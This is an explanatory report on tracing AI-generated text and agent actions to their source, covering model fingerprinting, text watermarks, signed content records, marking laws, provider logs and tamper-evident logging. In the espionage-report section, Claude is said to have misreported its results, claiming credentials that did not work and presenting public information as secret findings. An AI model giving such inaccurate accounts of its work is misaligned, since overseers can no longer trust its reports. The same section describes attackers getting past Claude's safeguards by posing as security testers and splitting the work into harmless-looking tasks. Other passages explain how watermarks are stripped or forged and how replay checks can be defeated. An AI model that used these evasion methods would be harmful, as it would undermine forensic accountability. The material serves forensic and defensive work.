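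Ordinary text, such as a phishing email, does not reveal the signature because it contains only the token chosen at each step, not the scores of all the alternatives. A checker can test for the signature only if someone saved the log-probabilities, from which the checker can recover the scores up to a constant. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

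The researchers imagine a law requiring providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could then help settle a lawsuit if a provider denied producing a harmful output. But the person suing would need to have saved the log-probabilities, which few users do.

### Scoring a recorded output

With the weights, investigators can feed a recorded text into a candidate model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

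log P(text) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

Investigators can then calculate the text's probability under other candidate models. If the suspected model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 2% higher than a rival does, the whole text is about 380 times as probable under the suspected model. This likelihood ratio applies only to the comparison with that rival.

Investigators who cannot get a suspected model's weights can use stand-ins. Ko and colleagues' method adapts one open model to imitate each model family, then compares how well the imitations predict the text. It limits the influence of any single token so that a few odd words cannot decide the result. The method identified the correct family 84.3% of the time when tested on new versions of the families and familiar kinds of text.

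An unknown prompt can distort these calculations. A strange sentence may be very improbable on its own but almost certain if the prompt included an instruction to repeat it. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also affects them. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate the temperature from the text, but the estimate depends on which model the investigator uses.

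A developer can sometimes test whether its model produced a text without knowing the prompt. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the last part of a model's training several times with the same data in a different order. They then checked whether the text was unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained copies. This is a strict comparison because the copies differ from the original only in that last part of training.

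With very small models, 320 tokens were enough to get a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. With a model of 7 billion parameters and 640 tokens, the typical result was almost as strong, but in a quarter of the trials, chance would produce the observed result at least 6% of the time. The test requires the developer's training records, and it loses power if somebody has fine-tuned the model heavily.

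### Regenerating an output despite numerical noise

Investigators can also try to reproduce the output with the model. Many servers choose each next token by taking the one with the highest value of s + T × g, where s is the token's score, T is the temperature and g is random noise. A number called a seed determines the noise, so the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should give the same text.

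Giving a suspected model the same prompt again often doesn't reproduce the original output, even with random sampling switched off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model, with random sampling off, produced 80 different outputs. Failure to reproduce an output is therefore weak evidence that the suspected model was not the source.

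In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the checker feeds the recorded text into the model and works out which token it would choose at each position. Each choice is based on the recorded tokens before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. With the same seed and settings, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where tokens differ, the checker measures the gap between their values. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or different settings.

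The checker first tests genuine runs on different hardware to learn how much variation is harmless. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model a slight change in temperature was hard to detect at all when the hardware varied.

Investigators often won't have the seed. They can use the average log-probability of the tokens instead, but detecting some changes then takes five to ten times as much text. An operator could also defeat this check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average matched the expected value.

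Other methods save evidence while the model is running. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes. A checker later runs the prompt and output through the claimed model and compares the values. In the researchers' tests, the method made no errors in detecting a different model, prompt or numerical precision, even across different graphics processors. They expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

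A matching record still does not prove that the model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write any text, run it through the model to calculate the internal values, and get a record that matches perfectly.

Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but can be very slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one system would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves only a sample of the computation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters, so errors can remain in the unchecked parts.

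### From the endpoint to the harmful output

Suppose police seize a server that holds an open-weight Qwen model, and they suspect its owner of sending 400 extortion emails. Their test questions show that the server runs Qwen. But the owner may have installed it last week and written the emails with a hosted model. To connect the model to the emails, the police would want to find the prompts on the server, reliably dated to before the emails were sent, and show that the model produces the same or very similar emails from those prompts.

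Even a perfect replay would identify only the weights, not the machine that ran them, because anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed could get the same text. The evidence against a server's owner would come from finding the prompts and seeds on that server and nowhere else.

If a live endpoint routes requests among several models, questions about random numbers may reach only the cheapest one. Investigators should therefore also ask the kinds of questions victims asked. If the operator has changed models since the fraud, a test that finds no match does not rule out the suspected model.

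### Preserving the model after an incident

A provider may update a model without changing its name. Names ending in "-latest" point to whatever version is current, so if an attacker's script called one in June, a test of that name in September may examine a different model. Bruckner excluded these names and used ones that each referred to a fixed version. Once a provider retires a version, outsiders may be unable to query it.

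Downloadable models can change too. Zeng and colleagues did not record the exact revisions of the 34 models they tested, so nobody can confirm that the files now online are the ones they used. An investigator with a seized server should copy the model files and calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The system prompt, settings, seeds, software versions and hardware type are also worth recording, since a replay may depend on any of them.

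For a closed model, investigators have to ask the developer to keep the weights and settings that were in use at the time of the incident. The developer could let an independent expert test the model without handing it over, but the expert would still need to know that the preserved copy was the one in use then.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers publish a hash-based commitment to each model when they deploy it. The commitment keeps the weights secret but would expose a later substitution. Providers would also save about a kilobyte of data for each token, so that an auditor could check individual answers. They could delete this data after a set period if nobody asked for an audit, so an investigation that began months later might have only the commitment to work with. (A later section covers the logs that providers keep and how to make tampering evident.)

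## Watermarks and signed content records

A provider can mark its model's output to make it easier to recognise. In text, the mark is usually a watermark hidden in the choice of words. Images and other files can also carry a signed content record, which is a cryptographically signed note about the file's origin.

A watermark test checks a text against a secret key, so unlike a style classifier, it doesn't need a list of candidate models. Text from an unknown model should come out as unmarked. But Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence normally exists only if the provider set up the marking beforehand.

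### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method. It changes how a model picks each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
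4. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
5. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores.

The lists change with the preceding token, so no word is green throughout a text. The bonus often determines which token the model picks when several have similar scores, but it rarely matters when only one token fits.

To test a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* turns the count into a z-score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) writes as:

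z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each token. Unmarked text of that length should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Under the normal approximation, unmarked text would score at least that high about 5 times in 10 million. Scanning a million such unmarked texts with this threshold would produce about 0.5 false alarms on average.

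The real number would probably be higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than expected. In this example, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 2.2 false alarms per million texts. Repetition can add more. If a contract repeats a clause ten times, a detector that counts every repetition will count the same chance green tokens ten times. An expert witness should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate on real unmarked texts of the same kind.

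### What a detection proves

A detected watermark shows that someone who held the key, or imitated its effects, probably marked at least part of the text. It doesn't show who requested the text, or even that the model composed it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. If a victim used Claude to translate a ransom note for her insurer, the translation would carry the mark even if a person had written the original. Investigators should therefore test the message as it arrived, not a copy that someone has since processed.

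Anyone with the key to detect a watermark can usually also produce one. A court would have to give an expert the key to get an independent check, or else rely on the provider's own detector, even if the provider was a party to the case.

If a developer uses the same watermark key for all its models, detecting the watermark identifies only the developer. A separate key for each version could also identify the version, and a separate key for each account could identify the customer.

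Using a separate key for each account would make false matches more likely, because the detector would have to try every key. With a million accounts and the threshold from the example, an unmarked text would match about 0.5 accounts by chance, on average. To reduce the chance of any false match to one in a million, the provider would need to require a z-score of about 7. At the same share of green tokens, that takes about 410 tokens instead of 200.

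Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation, and it may not identify the model version either. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for signs of the watermark without the key. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write a 40-digit number and complete a sentence with one of four fruits. Only the number's last digit varied. Because a watermark ties each choice to the tokens just before it, changing that digit should shift the choice of fruit in a similar way regardless of how the sentence begins.

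In September 2026, the share of answers naming a model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said it had watermarked, and by 12 points for Sonnet 5, which was not yet watermarked. By November, Anthropic had added the watermark to Sonnet 5, and its variation had risen to 47 points. Sonnet 5's pattern across digits also closely resembled Fable's (correlation 0.86), and two newer watermarked models showed similar patterns. This suggests that the models share keys. If they do, detecting the watermark would identify Anthropic but not the model version.

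The evidence is not conclusive. Haiku 4.5 showed no such shift after Anthropic marked it, while an unmarked Qwen model varied by 59 points. The planned test on Fable was also formally inconclusive, because 44% of the requests were refused and the refusal rate varied by digit. The change in Sonnet 5 is the most persuasive result, since Desyatirikov used the same prompts before and after it.

### SynthID and other marks in use

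Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. The text version chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. It assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1, calculated from a secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself. It then compares the candidates in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. Winners advance to further rounds, each of which uses a different key.

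Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. In a tournament with two candidates, "overcast" wins only if the software draws it twice, so "grey" wins 75% of the time. After other words, the key may give "overcast" the 1 instead, so neither word becomes more common overall. The detector averages the 0s and 1s for all the tokens in a text. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

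Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that Google opened its SynthID detector to anyone worldwide on 7 October 2026. The detector covers media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and can show which parts of an edited image carry the watermark. OpenAI has a public tool that checks images and audio for SynthID watermarks and signed records from its own products.

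Text watermarks are newer and harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text method, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the mark worldwide. The detector is in private preview, and those who can request access include law enforcement agencies, regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, at first only for users in the European Union. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that businesses using OpenAI's models through its API can choose to add the watermark. A fraudster who builds a phishing tool on the API is unlikely to add it.

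Providers have a reason to restrict access to text detectors, since a forger could use one to check whether a forgery works. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes how closely AI companies guard their detectors and keys. The restrictions also mean that a defendant or journalist who lacks access has to rely on the provider's word.

### Short, predictable and edited text

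The z-score grows only with the square root of a text's length. A 50-word phishing email has about 67 tokens. If 40% of them are green, as in the earlier example, z is only about 2.8, and about one in 440 unmarked texts would score that high. A company that used 2.8 as its threshold on a million unmarked messages would get more than 2,000 false alarms.

When a single message gives too little evidence, investigators can pool many messages from the same campaign. Suppose the 600 phishing emails in the haulage case contain 10,000 tokens after repeated passages are removed. Even if only 28% of the tokens are green, z is 6.9. Pooling is more reliable here than with a style classifier, which may make the same mistake about every email. A secret key is unrelated to an unmarked model's word choices, so chance matches should mostly cancel out. The investigators must still choose the emails before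 they see the scores.

Predictable text carries less of a signal however the provider designs the mark. After "2 + 2 =", a model has almost no choice about what to write. If one token has a probability of 99%, both candidates in a two-way tournament will be that token 98% of the time, so the key cannot affect the result. Anthropic expects less watermarking in code for this reason, with more of it in places such as comments. Attackers can remove comments automatically, so recovered malware may contain very little of the mark, and a one-line command contains even less.

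Editing weakens the signal beyond the words that were changed. In the version of SynthID that Desyatirikov used as a reference, the choice of each token depended on the preceding four. Changing one token can therefore spoil the evidence at five positions, its own and the next four. If editing removed half of the extra green tokens in the 200-token example, the green count would fall from 80 to 65 and the z-score from 4.9 to 2.4.

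Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Southern reports that OpenAI's tests also show editing can weaken its watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich deliberately removed watermarks with a success rate of about 85%. Their work predates the marks in Claude and ChatGPT, so the rate for those could differ.

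### Open-weight models and spoofing

Most text watermarks depend on the software that picks each token, not on the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce a watermark, but Liu and colleagues list targeted training as one way to remove such watermarks.

Desyatirikov cites research showing that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can learn the watermark. A distilled model's watermark, like its style, may therefore lead investigators to the wrong company.

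Forgers may also imitate a watermark. The ETH Zürich team made unwatermarked text appear watermarked in about 80% of its attempts. An attacker who did this with a threatening letter could make a provider look responsible for text its model never produced.

The possibility of forgery limits how much a high z-score can prove. Suppose investigators think that, if the suspected provider's model was not the source, there is a 1% chance that somebody successfully forged its watermark. The probability of finding the watermark in that case is then at least 1%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the provider's model being the source cannot exceed 100, whether z is 5 or 15.

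### Signed content records

The main standard for signed content records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When an image generator creates a file, its software writes a record of the file's origin, which may include the tool used and the time of creation. It also computes a hash of the image and signs the record and the hash with a private key. The signer is usually the company that runs the image generator or editing program, or a camera manufacturer.

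Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid result shows that a holder of the private key signed this record for this file, and that nobody has changed either since. It doesn't show that everything in the record is true. The record also may not identify a person. For example, the records Anthropic attaches to files such as PNG and JPEG images state only that Claude made or processed the file.

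Signed records have two advantages over watermarks. The chance of a random file passing the check is negligible, so investigators don't have to consider thresholds or the length of a text. Because the public key can verify a signature but not create one, the company can let anyone check its records without helping forgers.

The main weakness of signed content records is that they are easy to lose. Suppose a man uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a dented car and sends it to his insurer. If he sends the original file, the record may lead the insurer to OpenAI. If he sends a screenshot, the record is gone, and its absence isn't suspicious because many genuine photographs have no record either. OpenAI's tool might still find a SynthID watermark in the picture itself.

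C2PA's "durable" credentials can combine the two kinds of mark. According to TechInformed, they add an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content to the cryptographic link. If somebody strips the record from the file, a verifier may be able to use the watermark or fingerprint to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

A false record signed with a stolen or misused key passes the check. The company can revoke the key's certificate once it discovers the theft, but investigators still have to work out which records the company signed before the theft and which the thief may have signed afterwards. The thief could have put a false date in the record, so investigators need a timestamp from an independent service or a copy of the file from before the theft.

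### Legal duties to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by United Nations University, requires providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, the marking duties began on 2 August 2026.

Systems launched earlier had a transition period that seems to have ended on 2 December 2026. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives that date for the start of the duties but doesn't mention the transition. Investigators need to know what a provider was marking at the time of an incident. Anthropic still listed Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September 2026 but was marking its output by 8 November, so a phishing email that Sonnet 5 wrote in September would probably have no watermark, even though its output has one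 now.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code was published on 10 June 2026, and deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and certain kinds of AI-generated text. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But the signatories don't share one detector for text. An investigator can't use Anthropic's key to tell whether another company's model wrote something, so they may have to approach each provider separately.

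The code also makes allowances for short texts. One of the experts who led the drafting explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many phishing emails are shorter than that.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, applies to images, video and audio, but not text. The state soon amended it substantially through SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now also covers smaller providers whose systems are publicly accessible in California.

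Where technically feasible, these providers must put a hidden disclosure in the media their systems create. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking it. An investigator who finds such a disclosure in a fake video may learn the exact version and time, which is much more than Claude's text watermark provides. The identifier could help the provider find the matching request in its logs, if it kept them.

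SB 1000 also requires providers to withdraw permission or send a notice within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee has altered their system so that it no longer complies. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers have no duty to monitor licensees, so a developer may never learn that someone has removed the disclosure from a downloaded model.

TechInformed reports that the act imposes additional duties on large online platforms and sites that host generative AI systems from 1 January 2027, and on manufacturers of cameras and similar devices from 1 January 2028. The original act set a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day of a continuing violation separately.

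### Missing marks and agents' actions

A missing watermark is usually weak evidence that a model was not the source. Suppose a detector would find the watermark in 60% of a model's texts after the usual editing and copying, and almost never in other texts. A missing watermark is then 40% probable if the model was the source and nearly certain if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.4. If the probability that the model was the source was 50% before the test, it falls to about 29%. For short phishing emails, the detector might find only 10% of the watermarks. The ratio would then be about 0.9, and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

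A missing mark can be strong evidence that the suspected model did not write a text. If investigators have a long, unedited report, and the model would have left a detectable mark in 99% of such reports, the likelihood ratio for a missing mark is about 0.01. They would need to know that the provider had switched on the watermark for that model, product and region by the relevant date, and that nobody had rewritten the report.

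Marks are less useful for attributing what an agent does. Generating an image or a long article involves many small choices where software can place a signal, and the signal travels with each copy. An agent may delete a database with a one-line command that dozens of other models, or a human administrator, would have written identically, and the deletion itself carries no watermark. The EU's marking rules may not help either, since according to Uuk, the EU's AI Act Service Desk says the transparency rules apply to agents meant to interact with people or generate content.

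Agents sometimes leave longer texts, such as the notes on the German wiki. OpenAI announced its text watermark only in October 2026, months after its agents stopped posting there. If a developer watermarked text from its internal agents as well as its public products, investigators could pool thousands of such notes and test them together for the watermark.

A signed request is better evidence than a watermark for attributing an action, because a signature doesn't depend on how many ways the agent could have worded a command. ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its requests. But an attacker's harness can send unsigned requests, and a signature is useful as evidence only if the website stores it with the request.

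## Logs kept by developers and deployers

A log is a dated record of events that software writes as it runs. A website keeps one when it stores an agent's signed requests, and companies that host AI models keep them for billing, fixing faults and catching misuse. The companies' logs are often the best evidence in an attribution because they can connect an output to an account.

### What a useful log contains

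| Part of the record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Whether the model produced the text or command found at the scene, and what somebody asked it for |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and how to replay it |
| System prompt | What the deployer instructed the model to do |
| Tool calls and their results | What an agent tried to do, and what came back |
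| Time | Whether the request fits the order of events |
| Account and API key | Whose credentials paid for the request |
| Network address | Which machine sent the request |

No single company is likely to hold all the relevant logs. If an insurer runs a chatbot on a hosted model, the provider's log shows thousands of requests from the insurer's account, and only the insurer knows which customer typed which question. With an agent, the provider can record the command the model sent to the harness and the result the harness returned. But the harness controls which commands run, so investigators also need the deployer's or victim's log to show that the command was carried out.

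### From a trace to an account

Suppose the thief in the haulage case had deleted the API key from his script, leaving investigators with only the model's name and the 600 phishing emails. The provider could still search its records:

1. Limit the search to requests for that model in the days before the emails went out.
2. Look for outputs containing a distinctive sentence from one of the emails. If nothing matches exactly, look for close matches, because the thief may have edited the text.
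3. Take the matching request and find the others in the same session, meaning the run of requests that belong to one conversation or one agent's task.
4. Compare the session with the other evidence. It should contain the remaining emails, and each request should come before the victim received the message.
5. Look up the account behind the session, along with its payment details and the addresses that used it.

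An intrusion may leave no sentences to search for. Investigators can then use the times of the agent's actions in the victim's log. Suppose they have twelve such times, each accurate to within a few seconds, and an unrelated session has a one-in-ten chance of having sent a request at any one of them. If those chances are independent, the session would match all twelve about once in a trillion times. Even with a million sessions to search, a match by chance would be very unlikely. But an agent that sends a request every second will match any list of times, so the provider also has to check that the session contains the right commands. (The next section describes how two companies matched their records in this way.)

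Providers also look for misuse without waiting for a victim to come forward. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. These investigations start with a suspicious session and then try to identify the people it may have harmed.

### Stolen keys and missing logs

The last step, tracing the account to a person, fails if somebody stole the account or its key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing AI credentials, because the activity appears to come from the credentials' owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.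 Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Logs can still help when someone has stolen a customer's credentials. A dental surgery's software might normally send short requests for appointment reminders from one IP address during office hours. If 600 requests for payroll emails then come from a rented server at night, the provider can separate them from the surgery's own, and investigators can ask the hosting company who rented the server. This is harder if the thief copies the surgery's usual pattern of use or relays the traffic through its network.

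A deployer's log can also name the wrong model. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A customer who logged those requests would have recorded the model as "Claude", but Anthropic would have had no record of them.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the only logs are on that machine. It may hold prompts, session files and records from the harness, but its owner can delete these or avoid creating them. Investigators normally have to identify a suspect by other means before they can seize the machine, so they can use the logs to confirm a suspicion but seldom to find a first lead.

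### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

Developers can also use their logs to accuse a government. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A few of the attacks succeeded.

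The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the investigation to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers used many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude on different parts of the operation. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Human investigators then took over and spent the next ten days finding and banning the accounts.

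Anthropic was well placed to show that Claude took part, because the requests had passed through its systems. It estimated from their rate and pattern that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Requests peaked at several a second, which shows that a program was sending them, but the exact percentage depends on how the company counted the work.

The logs were less reliable as evidence of what had happened to the victims. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who accepted these reports without checking them would have counted break-ins that never occurred. Confirming a successful intrusion requires evidence from the victim's systems or some other check on the model's reports.

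The claim about China was an inference from several kinds of evidence. The full report gave no basis for it and no confidence level, but Anthropic stated "high confidence" in an accompanying summary. In his testimony Graham gave three reasons:

- technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location
- a choice of targets that matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party
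- working hours that followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, had given a similar account to the trade publication CyberScoop in November (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He added that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. The usage logs showed the group working mostly from 9am to 6pm, with weekends off. Klein said there was further evidence he could not divulge.

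The working hours are the weakest of these reasons. Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and anyone who wanted to implicate China could work Chinese office hours. The holidays narrow the location, but neither man named them, so outsiders could not check them against a calendar. Even if the pattern was not faked, it would fit a private Chinese company as well as a state agency. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic published no details of it. Like the FBI's comparisons in the Sony case, it is also only as reliable as the earlier attributions.

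Anthropic also did not define "high confidence". Under the US intelligence guide for cyberattacks, the phrase would mean that no reasonable alternative remained. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to use a private model, since a large American provider was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the attackers may have wanted to be seen. Graham said they chose Claude because American models were the most advanced. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

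### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that they could check very little of Anthropic's report. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as addresses and file hashes that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the best incident reports tend to include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing they could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

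Others doubted that the attacks had been as autonomous as reported. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one researcher who called the report a "marketing stunt" and another who questioned why the attackers got so much more cooperation from the model than other users did. US senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to the government to ask when Anthropic had notified it and which agencies were investigating.

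None of these complaints shows that Anthropic was wrong, but the company made at least one error that readers had no data to catch. It first reported in its summary that the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. Some outsiders may therefore have tested parts of the account, but the public doesn't know what they concluded.

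Later references add little. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes the attacker as having a "likely China nexus". This is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, and the entry gives no separate evidence for the link. Anthropic's September 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which may be deliberately softer or just loosely phrased.

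The same report discloses more about some newer cases, including indicators of compromise for several. It also links one espionage campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, and notes that Microsoft had separately described the same method of stealing data through hotel WiFi. Readers can compare the two companies' accounts, which nobody outside Anthropic's sharing agreements could do with the Chinese case in 2025.

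The September report also warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. Developers attributing an attack from their logs therefore can't assume that a government was behind it just because it was elaborate.

### Hash chains

If a developer does disclose its logs, outsiders need some assurance that nobody has changed them. A hash chain makes changes visible by building each entry's hash partly from the one before. If H is the hash function, it works as follows:

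1. The software writes the first entry, e₁, and calculates h₁ = H(e₁).
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes them together: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where ‖ means joining.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the company.
4. A checker later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the outside copy.

If an employee changes the model's name in entry 400 of a 1,000-entry log, h₄₀₀ and every later hash change, so the final hash no longer matches the outside copy. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

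Without the outside copy, the employee could change entry 400, recalculate the remaining 600 hashes and produce a chain that looks intact. The copy protects only the entries made before it. If the company sends out a hash every hour, somebody could still rewrite up to the last 59 minutes of entries.

A matching chain therefore proves that the entries and their order haven't changed since the outside copy was made. The entries could still have been false when written, and the software could have failed to record some events.

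### Merkle trees with published roots

To check one entry in a hash chain, an investigator may need a long stretch of the log, which could contain thousands of other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the steps are:

1. Hash each entry to get H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: P = H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) and Q = H(H(C) ‖ H(D)).
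3. Hash those two results together to get the root, R = H(P ‖ Q).
4. Publish the root somewhere the company cannot later alter it.

To prove that C was in the log, the company gives the checker C, H(D) and P. Without seeing A, B or D, the checker hashes C, combines that hash with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks whether the result is R.

The proof stays small as the log grows. For a million entries it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The company should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who received H(D) could guess the contents of D and check the guess by hashing it.

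Web browsers already rely on this method, through public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The designers of these logs had to deal with the possibility that a company would show different roots to different people. Independent observers can guard against this by comparing the roots they receive. A second kind of proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, so the company cannot drop entries without being detected.

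In the haulage case, a Merkle proof could show that the provider had recorded a particular request before it published that day's root. If it published the root before anyone reported the theft, it could not have invented the entry in response to the investigation. But a provider could hide a request by leaving it out of the tree before publishing the root, and no one could detect the omission from the root alone.

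### Signatures from protected hardware

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a record after software has written it. Protected hardware can provide some evidence about how the record came to exist. Certain processors can run a program in an isolated area that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read or change. Such a processor can sign records as follows:

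1. The processor hashes the program loaded into the isolated area. The program can in turn hash the model's weights.
2. The program creates a signing key that never leaves the isolated area.
3. The processor signs a statement that links this key to the hash of the program. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
4. For each request, the program signs the hashes of the prompt, output, model and settings, together with a number that goes up by one each time.
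5. A checker verifies the manufacturer's certificate, compares the program's hash with that of a version experts have inspected, and checks the signature on the record.

If everything matches, the record shows that a known program on a genuine processor ran a particular model on that prompt and got that output, which is much more than a hash chain can show. The records are also numbered in order, so a gap, such as a missing record 5,012, would be noticeable and need explaining.

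The signature still doesn't identify who sent the prompt, because the processor can't distinguish a thief's request from the owner's. It also doesn't rule out that the company ran another copy of the model on ordinary hardware without keeping a record. The protection is also limited when the suspect owns the machine. In October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the processors' secret signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, which a company running its own data centre has.

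All three methods will preserve a false entry. If a reseller labels another model's output as Claude's, or an agent reports that a failed break-in succeeded, the hashes and signatures will show only that the false statement has not changed since it was recorded. Investigators still have to compare the log with records that someone else kept.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

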